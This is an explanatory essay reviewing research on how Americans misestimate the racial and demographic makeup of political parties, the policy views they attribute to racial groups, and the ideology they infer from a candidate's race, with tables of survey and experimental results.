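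A standard version of this model uses odds, which compare the people in a group with the people outside it. It takes the logarithm of the odds, so that a share of 50 percent becomes zero, and calculates a weighted average:

log odds of answer = w × log odds of observed share + (1 − w) × log odds of expected share

The weight w is lower when people are less certain. If someone has observed a share of 24 percent, the expected share is 50 percent and w is one half, they will answer 36 percent.

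Guay and colleagues tested their account on 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They report that it explains much of the systematic error and does far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People made the same kind of mistake about the share of Americans who own a washing machine or have a valid passport, which is hard to explain by prejudice. In an earlier analysis of a poll in 14 countries, people's answers typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points, but differed by only 6 points from what the model predicted for a perfectly informed person.

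The model can also be applied to Ahler and Sood's survey. The last column of the table below assumes an expected share of 50 percent and sets w to 0.28, the value that fits the guess for Black Democrats. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | True share | Average guess | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: Black | 24 | 42 | 42 |
| Democrats: union members | 11 | 39 | 35 |
| Democrats: gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6 | 32 | 32 |
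| Democrats: atheist or agnostic | 9 | 29 | 34 |
| Republicans: earning over $250,000 | 2 | 38 | 26 |
| Republicans: evangelical | 34 | 42 | 45 |
| Republicans: Southern | 36 | 40 | 46 |
| Republicans: 65 or over | 21 | 39 | 41 |

When all eight groups share one weight, the predictions are within about 6 points of the guesses for every group except high earners. Representativeness does much worse on that group. With θ at 0.3, Bordalo's formula would produce a guess of 38 percent only if fewer than one Democrat in two million earned over $250,000.

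In the table, people's answers have little to do with the true numbers, as one would expect if most of them had no clear idea. The true shares run from 2 to 36 percent, but the average guesses run only from 29 to 42. This doesn't prove that the uncertainty model is right, because predicting 38 percent for every group would fit the guesses at least as well as the model does.

### What uncertainty cannot explain

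Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because people also underestimate groups that do not fit a party's image. When Ahler and Sood required answers to sum to 100, participants thought that 19 percent of Republicans earned under $50,000 a year, when the true share was 41 percent. They also put the share of Republicans aged 18 to 39 at 16 percent, about half the real figure. An image of Republicans as rich would explain the income error better than a pull towards a typical value, which would not normally turn 41 percent into 19. The underestimate of White Democrats fits the same pattern, although the uncertainty model could explain some of it.

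The uncertainty account also doesn't easily explain the finding about political interest. If people who follow politics are more certain of what they know, they should rely less on a general expectation and make smaller errors, but they made larger ones. Republicans' worse guesses about Democrats fit the model better, since people are probably less certain about a party they don't belong to.

Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to estimate the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country, and found that overestimation became more likely at each larger scale. This could be because people are less certain about places they don't know at first hand, or because they rely more on the media for those places and the media gives them a distorted picture.

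Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that some of the error arises when people look at a crowd, before anyone asks them for a number. In experiments they describe, participants saw sets of Black and White faces. When 45 percent of the faces were Black, the average estimate of the Black share was above 50 percent. Guay and colleagues' model cannot produce that result if people expect minorities to make up less than half of a population. Kardosh and Sklar think members of a minority stand out and are easier to remember, but they accept that uncertainty probably also contributes.

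It is less clear whether race itself adds to this effect. In one of the experiments, people overestimated the share of Black faces more than the share of White faces when each made up a quarter of the set. *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) disputes that this shows an effect of social status, and points out that the claim rested on a single experiment. Kardosh and Sklar now cite a replication with the same result. Even so, judging the makeup of a display of faces is very different from judging the makeup of a political party.

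Most of the 18-point error in people's guesses of the Black share of Democrats probably comes from a general tendency to overestimate small groups. The best available estimate of what people believe apart from that tendency is 28 percent, the average they gave when their answers had to sum to 100. Bordalo's formula reproduces that figure with θ at about 0.08, far below the 0.3 needed for the raw survey answer. Using raw guesses to measure how strongly people stereotype the parties therefore gives too large a number.

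### Party images and dislike of the other side

In an online survey in February 2016, 466 Americans chose the race of the typical supporter of each party. About two thirds correctly chose White for the Democrats, and almost everyone chose White for the Republicans. White respondents who pictured the typical Democrat as Black felt colder towards the Democratic Party than those who pictured the typical Democrat as White. They were also more conservative on the size of government, defence spending and the environment, though not on abortion.

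The same researchers had measured party images less directly in 2015, in case people were reluctant to admit them. They timed 396 people sorting Black and White faces together with party symbols. Someone who links Democrats with Black people should sort faster when the two share a key. White Republicans did, but White Democrats were faster when Democrats shared a key with White faces. People seemed to associate their own party with their own race. Among White participants, a stronger link between Democrats and Black people again went with cooler feelings towards the Democratic Party.

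Neither result shows that the image causes the dislike, because White people who already dislike Democrats may come to picture them as unlike themselves. The participants were volunteers from Mechanical Turk, and too few were Black to support strong conclusions about Black respondents.

National survey data suggest that feelings about race and party have become more closely connected. In 1980, respondents who felt warmest towards White people rated the Democratic Party about 10 points higher than those who felt coldest, after accounting for their feelings about Black people. By 2016, the warmest respondents rated the party about 10 points lower than the coldest. In *The Inseparability of Race and Partisanship in the United States*, Sean Westwood and Erik Peterson studied this connection with 5,496 respondents in three behavioural games, which measure how people treat one another through their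 choices instead of asking about their feelings. Westwood and Peterson argue that the two kinds of feeling now move together, so that something that changes how people respond to the other party also changes how they respond to another race. If so, it is difficult to say whether a given reaction is racial or partisan.

Democrats' dislike of Republicans seems to depend more on what they think Republicans believe. *Perceived Opposition to Racially Progressive Policies and Negative Affect toward the Republican Party among Democrats*, by Reny, Zhirkov and Bae, reports a survey of 3,109 Americans in June 2023. This survey is the source of the PsyPost finding about how people picture Republicans. Each person rated how typical 20 invented Republican supporters seemed. The researchers randomly varied the supporters' race, age, class, religion, political views and other traits to measure how much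 each trait affected the ratings.

Believing that Black people should help themselves, rather than that the government should help them, did more than any other trait to make someone seem like a typical Republican to Democrats. Among non-White Democrats, this belief mattered much more than wanting a smaller government. Reny and colleagues also compared these ratings with how much each person liked the Republican Party. White Democrats who more strongly associated Republicans with racial or economic conservatism liked the party less. Among non-White Democrats, only associating Republicans with racial conservatism predicted dislike. Seeing Republicans as White did not predict dislike in either group.

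This last part is a correlation based on one question about racial policy. It also does not contradict the research on images of Democrats. White Republicans may dislike Democrats partly because of who they think belongs to the party, while Democrats may dislike Republicans mainly for the policies they think Republicans want.

In *The Partisan Next Door* (2021), Ethan Busby and colleagues found that people who describe the parties in terms of personal traits, such as honesty or selfishness, are the most hostile to the other side, more so than people who think in terms of issues. Reny and colleagues found that Democrats disliked Republicans more when they attributed conservative racial views to them. These findings could both be true, because thinking about issues may make people less hostile on average while still leaving them hostile to a party whose position they find offensive.

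### Are stereotypes accurate?

The psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that stereotypes are often fairly accurate, and that his colleagues were too quick to assume otherwise. Bordalo and colleagues describe the research as mixed, quoting the psychologist David Schneider's conclusion that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". Many studies have found roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, while others found that people exaggerate or understate the differences. For beliefs about political groups, the evidence points more towards exaggeration.

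Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Researchers often calculate the correlation between people's estimates and the true figures, which is high when the estimates put the groups in the right order and get the relative sizes of the gaps between them roughly right. In Pew's 2026 data, 39 percent of White, 57 percent of Hispanic and 73 percent of Black adults were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Someone who guessed 22, 58 and 90 percent would have a perfect correlation, despite doubling every difference between the groups and being 17 points wrong about two of them.

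Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian object to measuring stereotypes with percentages, because people usually hold them as general statements, such as "Black people are Democrats", that don't specify a number. People will agree that mosquitoes carry a disease when only a tiny fraction do, yet someone who hears a general statement about an unfamiliar group may take it to apply to nearly every member. People could therefore give accurate percentages in a survey and still treat individuals as if the stereotype were always true.

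A 2019 British experiment found that people can be accurate about groups yet overconfident about individuals. More than 3,300 people read descriptions of real voters, including their age, income, education and ethnicity, and estimated how likely each was to have voted Conservative rather than Labour, or to have voted to leave the European Union. On average, they were right about which way each characteristic pointed, except that they wrongly thought graduates leaned Conservative. They did not generally exaggerate the differences, perhaps because each description contained many details. But they often said they were completely certain how a particular person had voted, even though the descriptions could not justify certainty.

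## What people expect racial groups to want from government

People expect racial groups to hold particular views on issues as well as to support particular parties. Someone might expect Asian Americans to favour more immigration but have no strong view on welfare. The most detailed evidence comes from five studies that Craig and colleagues published in September 2022.

They compared two hypotheses. The first, the "White-minority dichotomy", is that people expect all racial minorities to side with one another against Whites, whatever the issue. Earlier research had found that people expect groups with a history of discrimination to sympathise with each other. Spanish students, for example, expected gay people and people with dwarfism to be more tolerant of immigrants than bank employees would be.

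According to "policy-stereotype matching", people's expectations of what a racial group wants depend on what the policy is about and on two stereotypes of the group: its status (wealth, education and prestigious work) and its foreignness. Participants in *The Comparative Status Hypothesis* gave White Americans an average status rating of 7.45, Asian Americans 6.22, Hispanic Americans 4.47 and Black Americans 4.45. Americans tend to see Whites as the most American group, Black Americans as somewhat less so, and Hispanic and Asian Americans as the most foreign. If people match stereotypes to policies, they should expect Asian Americans to lean towards Whites' views on welfare, and Black Americans to lean towards Whites' views on immigration.

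### Expected support for seven policies

In the first study, 199 US citizens recruited through Mechanical Turk, almost three quarters of them White, judged seven policies. They saw welfare, low-income housing, affirmative action and taxes on the wealthy mainly as matters of status, and immigration, deportation and making English the national language mainly as matters of who counts as American. They then guessed how strongly each racial group supported each policy, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly in favour). These were the average guesses for three of the policies.

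| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More welfare | 3.41 | 4.13 | 5.46 | 5.68 |
| English as the national language | 5.61 | 3.37 | 2.64 | 4.47 |
| More immigration | 3.07 | 5.10 | 5.77 | 3.97 |

The researchers scored how closely each participant's four guesses followed each hypothesis and subtracted one score from the other. Policy-stereotype matching fitted the guesses better for five of the seven policies, with modest effect sizes (r between 0.19 and 0.35). There was no clear difference for deportation. The guesses for affirmative action were slightly closer to the White-minority dichotomy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

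People still expected the group in the middle to differ from Whites. On welfare, they thought Asian Americans were roughly neutral and White Americans mildly opposed. On English as the national language, the guess for Black Americans was about as close to the guess for Asian Americans as to the one for Whites. Participants put Whites at the conservative end on all seven policies, as the White-minority dichotomy hypothesis suggests, but that hypothesis doesn't account for how much people expect minorities to differ from one another. On immigration, the guess for Hispanic Americans was 1.8 points higher than the one for Black Americans, twice the gap between the guesses for Black and White Americans.

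Craig and colleagues found similar results in two more samples, of 571 and 264 people, in which they deliberately included more members of racial minorities. Participants' own race made a difference in only 3 of 18 tests, so White people were not the only ones who held these expectations.

People in the smaller sample also rated how much six of the policies affected each group. They thought welfare affected Asian Americans less than Whites, yet they expected Asian Americans to support it more. So people can't be inferring a group's views only from what the group stands to gain or lose.

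### Which groups people put together

The same 264 people imagined groups forming coalitions over these six policies and placed each group in favour, opposed or neutral. Random placement would have put any two groups together a third of the time. Assuming everyone completed the task, the published test statistics imply that about 89 percent put Black and Hispanic Americans together on welfare, and about 69 percent put Asian and Hispanic Americans together on immigration.

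Expectations about which group would side with Whites were less consistent. About 39 percent grouped Asian and White Americans together on welfare, barely more than chance. About 59 percent grouped Black and White Americans together on making English the national language, but that pairing was no more common than chance on immigration and deportation. People seem more confident that disadvantaged groups will side with each other than that the group in the middle will side with Whites.

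Craig and colleagues suspect that reminders of discrimination make people think more in terms of Whites against everyone else. This would help to explain the result for affirmative action, a policy meant to counter discrimination. Knowles, Tropp and Mogami (2021) argue that some White Americans, particularly Republicans, are prone to believe that non-White groups collude. An average over all participants could hide the fact that some of them think this way.

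People can also come to expect Whites to ally with another group. In one experiment in *Status-based coalitions* (Craig and Lee, 2022), drawing attention to the growing political power of Hispanic Americans led White participants to expect White and Asian Americans to support each other.

### An invented immigrant group

Participants know many things about real groups besides their status and how foreign they seem. To isolate those two traits, Craig and colleagues invented an immigrant group, the "Gestavians", and had 410 White students at a Midwestern university read an article about them. Each student read one of four randomly assigned versions. The article gave the Gestavians' poverty rate as either 12 percent, close to the 10 percent it gave for White Americans, or 26 percent. It also described them as either assimilated, with 84 percent already citizens, or unassimilated, with 84 percent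 not yet citizens.

Students expected poorer Gestavians to support policies such as welfare and a higher minimum wage more strongly than better-off Gestavians would, with average ratings of 5.75 and 4.94 on the seven-point scale. They expected assimilated Gestavians to be neutral about making English the official language (4.03) and unassimilated ones to oppose it (2.67). When the article described Gestavians as poor, the odds that a student would put them in a coalition with Black and Hispanic Americans were 3.7 times higher on welfare and 7.1 times higher on low-income housing.

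Describing Gestavians as assimilated had weaker effects on other questions. Students expected even assimilated Gestavians to want more immigration (5.65, compared with 6.09 for unassimilated ones). The description did not reliably change what students expected Gestavians to think about deportation, or whether students grouped them with Asian and Hispanic Americans on immigration. People may assume that any immigrant group wants more immigration.

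Because only the description varied, the experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a group's status change what people expect it to want. It does not show that people reasoned badly, since someone told that a quarter of a group lives in poverty has a sensible reason to expect it to favour welfare. Whether such reasoning produces false beliefs about real groups depends on what those groups want.

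### What the groups actually want

Craig and colleagues checked the expectations against two sets of data. The first covered 31,680 people interviewed between 1984 and 2016 for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They answered questions about spending on welfare, food stamps and aid to the poor, and about how many immigrants the country should admit. The second came from exit polls of 15,006 California voters on four ballot propositions, all of which passed. These are the percentages of each group that voted for each proposition, according to Craig and colleagues' analysis:

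| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 63 (1986): make English the official language | 78 | 52 | 47 | 68 |
| Proposition 187 (1994): restrict public services for undocumented immigrants | 63 | 48 | 22 | 47 |
| Proposition 209 (1996): ban affirmative action | 58 | 35 | 38 | 14 |
| Proposition 30 (2012): raise income tax on high earners | 50 | 61 | 53 | 75 |

The researchers tested whether policy-stereotype matching described these real opinions and votes better than the White-minority dichotomy did. It showed no statistically significant advantage on any of the eight questions, though it came close on Proposition 63. On Proposition 187, Asian voters were more than twice as likely as Hispanic voters to support the restrictions, and voted almost exactly as Black voters did. People had expected Asian and Hispanic Americans to take the same side on such issues.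 On Proposition 30, Hispanic voters were closer to White voters than Asian voters were, the reverse of what people expected on taxes.

The groups still differed, sometimes by a lot. White and Black voters were 44 points apart on Proposition 209. The test also did not measure whether people had ranked the groups correctly, and on some issues they had. In the national survey, support for welfare spending was lowest among White Americans, followed by Asian, Hispanic and Black Americans, which is the order people guessed. The vote on Proposition 63 also matches the order they guessed on English as the national language. On immigration, the guessed order only swaps Asian and Hispanic Americans, whose actual averages were almost identical.

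Craig and colleagues conclude that the expectations reflect stereotypes more than the groups' real views. That fairly describes the alliances people imagine, but it understates how often people are right about the direction of the differences between groups. They do seem to get the size wrong. On immigration, the guessed gap between White and Hispanic Americans covered 45 percent of the available scale, while the gap in the national survey covered only about 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the two questions used different wording and scales, but it fits the tendency to exaggerate real differences.

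The data also have weaknesses that make it hard to rule out the expected alliances. Only 512 people in the national survey were Asian American, less than 2 percent of the sample, although the prediction about welfare depends mainly on Asian Americans' views. The estimate for Asian voters on Proposition 209 is so imprecise that it does not differ significantly from any other group's. The researchers also adjusted the survey averages for age, gender, education and year, so the adjusted figures compare otherwise similar people, whereas participants were guessing about the groups as they are.

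In the second study, Craig and colleagues also asked participants for their own views on the same policies, using the same wording as for the guesses, which avoids some of these problems. Policy-stereotype matching did no better on these answers. In the few cases where one hypothesis fitted better, it was the White-minority dichotomy. The participants were online volunteers, so they may not represent their groups.

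### How old figures can mislead

Opinion has changed since most of these surveys. Jessee (2026), in *Americans’ ideological differences have decreased by race, increased by education*, estimated how liberal or conservative more than 250,000 people were from their answers to 132 policy questions, asked in presidential election years from 2008 to 2024. The model gives each person a position x on a line from liberal to conservative, and calculates the chance of a particular answer to question j as

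P(answer) = Φ(βⱼx − αⱼ)

Here Φ converts any number into a probability, β measures how sharply the question divides liberals from conservatives, and α adjusts for how popular the answer is overall. One unit on the final scale is one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people are.

Black respondents' average score, where negative numbers are more liberal, moved from −0.59 in 2008 to −0.16 in 2024, and the gap between Black and White respondents shrank from 0.62 to 0.27. Hispanic respondents also moved right, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation, while White and Asian averages changed little. By 2024, Asian Americans were on average the most liberal of the four groups, slightly ahead of Black Americans, though Black voters remained the most Democratic.

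The belief that Black Americans are the most liberal group overall therefore fits 2008 better than 2024. But Jessee's scale combines taxes, abortion, immigration and many other issues, so it cannot show whether Black Americans are still the strongest supporters of welfare.

### Acting on an expectation

An expectation can influence what people do even when it is wrong. In their last study, Craig and colleagues described two imaginary state ballot measures to 409 White students, one to increase low-income housing and one to make English the official language. For each measure, students chose between a voting method that would supposedly give Black voters more influence and one that would supposedly give Asian voters more influence. They also decided whether to send volunteers to a mostly Black or a mostly Asian community to raise turnout.

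Students expected Black Americans to support both measures more than Asian Americans would. The more a student supported a measure, the more likely they were to choose the options that would help Black voters. On low-income housing, the correlation was 0.31 for the voting method and 0.23 for the volunteers. On official English, it was 0.24 for both.

The result for low-income housing has another possible explanation. Students who wanted more housing thought Black Americans would benefit from it, so they may have wanted to help Black Americans generally. That explanation fits poorly with official English, a conservative cause whose supporters also favoured Black turnout. Those students were more likely trying to get more votes for their side.

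The strategic effect was small. The correlation of 0.24 means that students' own views accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in their choices. When students had to choose one community for the volunteers, 80 percent chose the Black community for the housing measure and 44 percent did for the English one. When they could divide the time between the two communities, they gave the Black community 56 percent on housing and 48 percent on English. The choices had no real consequences, and students at one university are a poor guide to how party officials or campaign managers behave. The students were also more liberal on both measures than they believed White Americans in general were.

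### Why one score per group is not enough

Many studies ask only how liberal or conservative a group is. In *Ideology and Prejudice* (Chambers, Schlenker and Collisson, 2013), African Americans counted as a liberal group and businesspeople as a conservative one. This research is the basis for the finding that people see Black and Hispanic Americans as more liberal than the other two groups. *Registered report* (Thompson, Cassario and colleagues, 2025) had 100 Americans rate groups from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Black people averaged about 36, on the liberal side but closer to the midpoint than to the liberal end.

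Chambers and colleagues tested whether such beliefs explain why conservatives tend to feel less warmly than liberals towards Black Americans. In two experiments, they described individuals as Black or White and gave them liberal or conservative opinions on six divisive issues (Association for Psychological Science, *Politics and Prejudice*). Liberals and conservatives both preferred people who agreed with them, and the person's race made no difference. This suggests that some apparent racial dislike is a reaction to the politics people assume a group has. It does not show that race never matters, because participants were told the opinions they would otherwise have had to guess.

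Thompson and colleagues' results give mixed support to this idea. Across 18 groups, how liberal or conservative a group seemed predicted very well whether liberals or conservatives disliked it more. But when the researchers left out Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, perceived ideology no longer predicted this significantly better than assuming no relationship. That analysis was unplanned and covered only 14 groups.

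A single rating of how liberal each group is also cannot describe the expectations that Craig and colleagues found. Their first group of participants thought Black Americans supported welfare more than Asian Americans did, by 1.55 points, but supported immigration less, by 1.13 points. Ranking either group as more liberal overall would reverse what participants expected on one of the two issues. Averaging the issues leaves a difference of only about 0.2 points, which hides the larger differences they expected on each. "Black people are liberal" is therefore too simple even as a summary of the stereotype, whether or not the stereotype is true.

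The problem extends beyond race. In *Social and Economic Ideologies Differentially Predict Prejudice Across the Political Spectrum* (Crawford, Brandt and colleagues, 2017), 151 people rated 78 groups separately on social and economic policy. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.50, so one accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Using two scores would keep more information, but a general "social" score would still combine issues as different as abortion and the status of English. Craig and colleagues tested seven policies, all clearly connected to status or American identity, so their results do not show what people expect racial groups to think about abortion, gun control or foreign policy.

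## What people infer about one person from race

People who hold a belief about a group may still judge one member differently, especially after hearing that person's own opinions. Experiments with invented political candidates are the best test of this. Researchers describe a candidate, randomly vary the candidate's race while keeping everything else the same, and ask people how liberal the candidate is. Because race is assigned at random, any difference in the average ratings beyond sampling error comes from the mention of race.

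Invented candidates provide a cleaner test of whether people infer ideology from race than real politicians do, because they have no record beyond what the researchers wrote. Black members of Congress take more liberal positions than White members on average, so a voter who thinks a Black representative is more liberal than a White one may be right. The test is still imperfect because an invented candidate's race can also change what people assume about other things, such as the district the candidate comes from.

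### Candidates with and without a party

In a 1995 study of candidates without party labels by Carol Sigelman and colleagues, people rated Black candidates as more liberal than White candidates who took the same moderate or conservative positions, according to Wu and Huber (2024), in *How and when candidate race affects inferences about ideology and group favoritism*. Monika McDermott's 1998 study of polling data found that liberals were more likely to vote for a hypothetical Black candidate than for a White one, and that people expected Black candidates to focus more on social issues such as ending discrimination. Liberals may have favored the Black candidate because they assumed the candidate was liberal, or because they wanted to elect a Black candidate whatever the candidate's views.

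Other early studies found no difference in how people saw Black and White politicians. Jones (2014), in *Revisiting Stereotypes of Non-White Politicians’ Ideological and Partisan Orientations*, attributes part of the disagreement to method, because some researchers inferred people's views from their votes and others asked about racial groups in general.

Jones asked about individual politicians directly. In July 2011, about 1,850 American adults, with roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White people, viewed the web page of an invented member of Congress. According to *Voters perceive non-white politicians as more liberal* (Dolan, 2013), the page belonged to Joe Washington, who was Black, Jose Gonzalez, who was Hispanic, or Joe Mueller, who was White. The page listed the representative's positions on President Obama's health care law, the 2009 economic stimulus, a path to citizenship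 for immigrants, higher taxes on incomes of $250,000 or more, and racial profiling by airport security.

Participants rated Washington 2.76 percentage points more liberal than Mueller, and Gonzalez 2.44 points more liberal, although all three held the same positions. Participants were also more likely to think that the two non-White representatives were Democrats. The stereotype persisted even when the representative had a conservative record. These gaps are small, but participants had five stated positions to judge by, so race should have had little effect on their ratings.

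Jones did not tell participants the representative's party, which is one of the first things voters usually learn. In a 2016 experiment, Karl and Ryan varied both race and party. People saw Black candidates as more liberal than White ones only when the candidates had no party label. If that result holds generally, experiments that leave out the party exaggerate how much voters rely on race. However, people still expected Black candidates of either party to prioritize issues connected with race. The candidates in Karl and Ryan's experiment also took no positions on issues.

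### A Democrat with stated positions

Wu and Huber gave people both kinds of information. All of their candidates were Democrats, as most Black candidates are, and each took a moderate or liberal position on each of two issues chosen at random from abortion, taxes, health care and energy. The candidates were also equally likely to say nothing about affirmative action or to take a liberal, moderate or conservative position on it.

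The first experiment had 2,467 participants, recruited through Lucid Marketplace, an online survey platform. The article dates it to early 2020, but the *Online Appendix for How and When Candidate Race affects Inferences about Ideology* (2024) says spring 2021. Each participant read about one Black or White candidate, a state legislator aged 40 to 60. The conservative position was to replace affirmative action with programmes for economically disadvantaged people of any race.

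People rated Black candidates 0.031 more liberal than White candidates on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a fifth of one step on the seven-point scale they used to answer. They rated candidates who would allow abortion at any time 0.043 more liberal than those who would limit it in the third trimester.

In the second experiment, in January 2022, 1,447 people each rated five candidate profiles. Wu and Huber added Asian and Hispanic candidates to make the study's purpose less obvious. They also gave the racial make-up of each candidate's district and Joe Biden's share of its vote in 2020, in case people had been guessing the district from the candidate's race. The conservative position was now to end affirmative action altogether. This time people rated Black candidates only 0.009 higher than White ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Ratings differed by 0.064 in the same comparison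 of abortion positions, about seven times as much.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. An average that gives more weight to the second, more precise estimate puts the gap at about 0.014, less than a tenth of one step on the seven-point scale.

The next table compares Black and White candidates who took the same stand on affirmative action. A positive number under "ideology" means people saw the Black candidate as more liberal. A positive number under "favouritism" means they expected the Black candidate to favour Black constituents over White ones more than the White candidate would.

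| Stand on affirmative action | Ideology, first experiment | Ideology, second experiment | Favouritism, first experiment | Favouritism, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Expand it | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Keep it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Replace it (first) or end it (second) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Wu and Huber conclude that a Black candidate can substantially reduce the ideology gap by taking a conservative position on affirmative action. In the first experiment the gap fell by about two fifths, from 0.042 to 0.024, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small to measure the reduction precisely. The pattern is also irregular, because the gap vanished for candidates who wanted to keep affirmative action, a less conservative position than replacing it.

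In the second experiment, there was no racial gap to reduce among candidates who said nothing about affirmative action. Among those who wanted to end it, people saw Black candidates as slightly more liberal than White ones. Better evidence for Wu and Huber's conclusion is that a Black candidate who wanted to end affirmative action seemed less liberal, by 0.040, than a White candidate who did not mention it. People clearly take account of what a Black candidate says, but they may still rate a Black and a White candidate differently when both say the same thing.

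### Whom people expect a candidate to favour

The favouritism gap was much more consistent. Wu and Huber asked how fair the candidate would be to various groups in the first experiment, and how much the candidate would prioritise each group's interests in the second. In both, people expected Black candidates to favour Black constituents more than White candidates would, whatever the candidate's position on affirmative action.

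A conservative stand changed this expectation for candidates of both races, and the gap between them remained. In the second experiment, a score of zero meant equal priority for Black and White constituents, and a negative score meant more priority for White constituents. In a district that was 63 percent White, a Black candidate who did not mention affirmative action scored 0.12, and one who wanted to end it scored 0.05. The scores for White candidates also fell, from −0.07 to −0.17. People therefore expected a Black candidate who opposed affirmative action to treat the two groups almost equally, and a White candidate who opposed it to favour White constituents.

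This is likely because the two questions require different evidence. A position on affirmative action is part of what makes someone liberal or conservative, so it is direct evidence of ideology. It is weaker evidence of whose phone calls a representative will return or which neighbourhood will get a new clinic. People may think shared race affects those choices even among politicians with identical platforms. Black and White participants had similar expectations, as did Democrats and Republicans, so hostility towards Black candidates cannot be the whole explanation.

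Wu and Huber's candidates had no real constituents, so the experiments cannot show whether the expectation is accurate. The expectation does not necessarily reduce a candidate's support, because some voters want a representative who will pay more attention to Black constituents. The candidate's race had no clear effect on how participants said they would vote.

These experiments covered only Democrats. People might make different assumptions about a Black Republican's ideology but the same assumptions about favouritism.

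Most of this research also overlooks differences among Black candidates. In *The Caucasian Persuasion*, Yadon (2026) digitally altered candidates' skin tone and asked White Americans to rate them. They rated a darker-skinned Black woman more favourably than either a lighter-skinned Black woman or a darker-skinned Black man, including on whether they would vote for her. These are general ratings, not ratings of ideology, but they suggest that results for one Black candidate may not apply to another.

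### Checking perceptions of real politicians

Studies of real candidates have to account for differences in the candidates' actual politics. Researchers usually do this with scores based on how members of Congress vote or who donates to their campaigns. They then test whether voters see a Black candidate as more liberal than a White candidate with a similar score.

In *Black candidates are perceived as more liberal than similar white candidates*, Jacobsmeier (2015) used voting records and surveys about House elections from 1978 to 2004 and in 2010. White voters were nearly twice as likely to call a moderately liberal incumbent "extremely liberal" if the incumbent was Black rather than White. They were also about 15 percent more likely to place the Black incumbent left of moderate. Jacobsmeier estimates that a Black Democrat in a typical district would lose about 7 percent of the White vote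 as a result. The mistake can change the vote of someone whose views lie between those of the two candidates, because seeing the Democrat as further left makes the Republican seem closer.

That loss can occur even if voters don't dislike Black politicians. *When it comes to supporting candidates, ideology trumps race and gender* (2020) reports research by Hui Bai in which even voters who expressed prejudice against minorities were more likely to support the candidates closest to their own ideology, whatever the candidates' race. If ideology matters that much, misjudging a candidate's ideology can also affect whether voters support them.

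Whether voters make this mistake may depend on their party. *Independents are less likely to vote for Democratic minority candidates* (Fulton and Gershon, 2018) used a 2006 survey and found that White independents and Republicans saw non-White Democratic candidates as more liberal than White ones, while White Democrats saw no difference. Fulton and Gershon controlled for voting records, donations and the opinions of well-informed people in each district. They estimate that the perceived difference reduced the chance of supporting a non-White Democrat by 25.5 percent among independents and by about 6 percent among Republicans. They counted anyone who leaned towards a party as a partisan, so the 25.5 percent figure applies only to independents with no leaning.

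Fulton and Gershon grouped all non-White candidates together, but *When Does Race Matter?* (Visalvanich 2016) looked at Black, Latino and Asian American candidates separately. It used White respondents' answers to large surveys in 2010 and 2012, along with a measure of candidates' ideology based on donations. The odds that a respondent would place a Democratic candidate further to the left were about 76 percent higher for a Black candidate than for a comparable White one, and about 68 percent higher for a Latino candidate. For an Asian American candidate they were 19 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

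Among Republicans, Visalvanich found no clear difference for any group. If people relied on race alone, they should have seen Black Republicans as more liberal than White Republicans. But only 28 Black, 43 Latino and 8 Asian American Republicans ran in those elections, and the result for Asian Americans is especially imprecise.

Racial hostility does not explain the findings for Black Democrats well. White respondents with the most sympathetic racial attitudes exaggerated the liberalism of Black candidates more than those with the most negative attitudes. For Latino candidates, the perceived difference was significant only among respondents with the most negative attitudes. Hostility was more closely linked to doubts about the competence of Black and Latino Democrats. Such doubts can lose a candidate votes even when voters judge the candidate's ideology correctly.

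These studies all hold constant what researchers know about a candidate, but most voters have never seen the candidate's voting record. Suppose a voter knows only that their representative is a Black Democrat, and guesses that the representative is about as liberal as the average Black Democrat in the House. If the representative is actually a moderate, the guess will be too liberal, and a researcher who compares it with the voting record will find a racial misperception, even though the voter made reasonable use of limited information. The studies establish that Black candidates with moderate records are at a disadvantage because of their group's average record, but they cannot establish that voters ignored better information.

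### Asian American candidates

In the elections Visalvanich studied, 80 percent of Black candidates, 79 percent of Asian American candidates and 59 percent of Latino candidates were Democrats. Yet voters treated Latino candidates, not Asian American ones, like Black candidates. This pattern fits people's stereotypes of the groups, including the belief that Asian Americans want less from the welfare state, better than it fits the party mix of the candidates voters see.

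The comparison is only suggestive, since just 37 Asian Americans ran and voters could usually see their party. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Visalvanich, in *Asian Candidates in America* (2016), showed 1,652 White participants two candidates for San Diego city council. When the candidates had the same biography and participants had little other information, they preferred "David Wong" to "Carl Guenther". The article's surveys about real candidates suggested that White voters saw Asian American Democrats as less extreme than comparable White Democrats. Wu and Huber's second experiment found almost no difference in perceived ideology between Asian and White Democrats. By contrast, Gender on the Ballot's *The Effects of Gender and Race in Asian American Women’s Political Campaigns* reports an experiment in which people rated Asian American women candidates as more liberal than White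 women candidates but were also more willing to vote for the Asian American women.

### How much race should count

Someone who knows nothing about a candidate except race has a reason to use it. In Visalvanich's data, 80 percent of Black candidates and 44 percent of White candidates were Democrats. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which further evidence should change those figures. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

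odds of being a Democrat after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | Democrat) ÷ P(evidence | Republican)

Suppose 5 percent of Democratic candidates and 90 percent of Republican candidates promise to cut taxes on high incomes, whatever their race. If a candidate makes this promise, the odds that the candidate is a Democrat are divided by 18. For a Black candidate, they fall from 4 to 0.22, a probability of 18 percent. A second position that is equally informative, and independent of the first within each party, divides the odds by 18 again.

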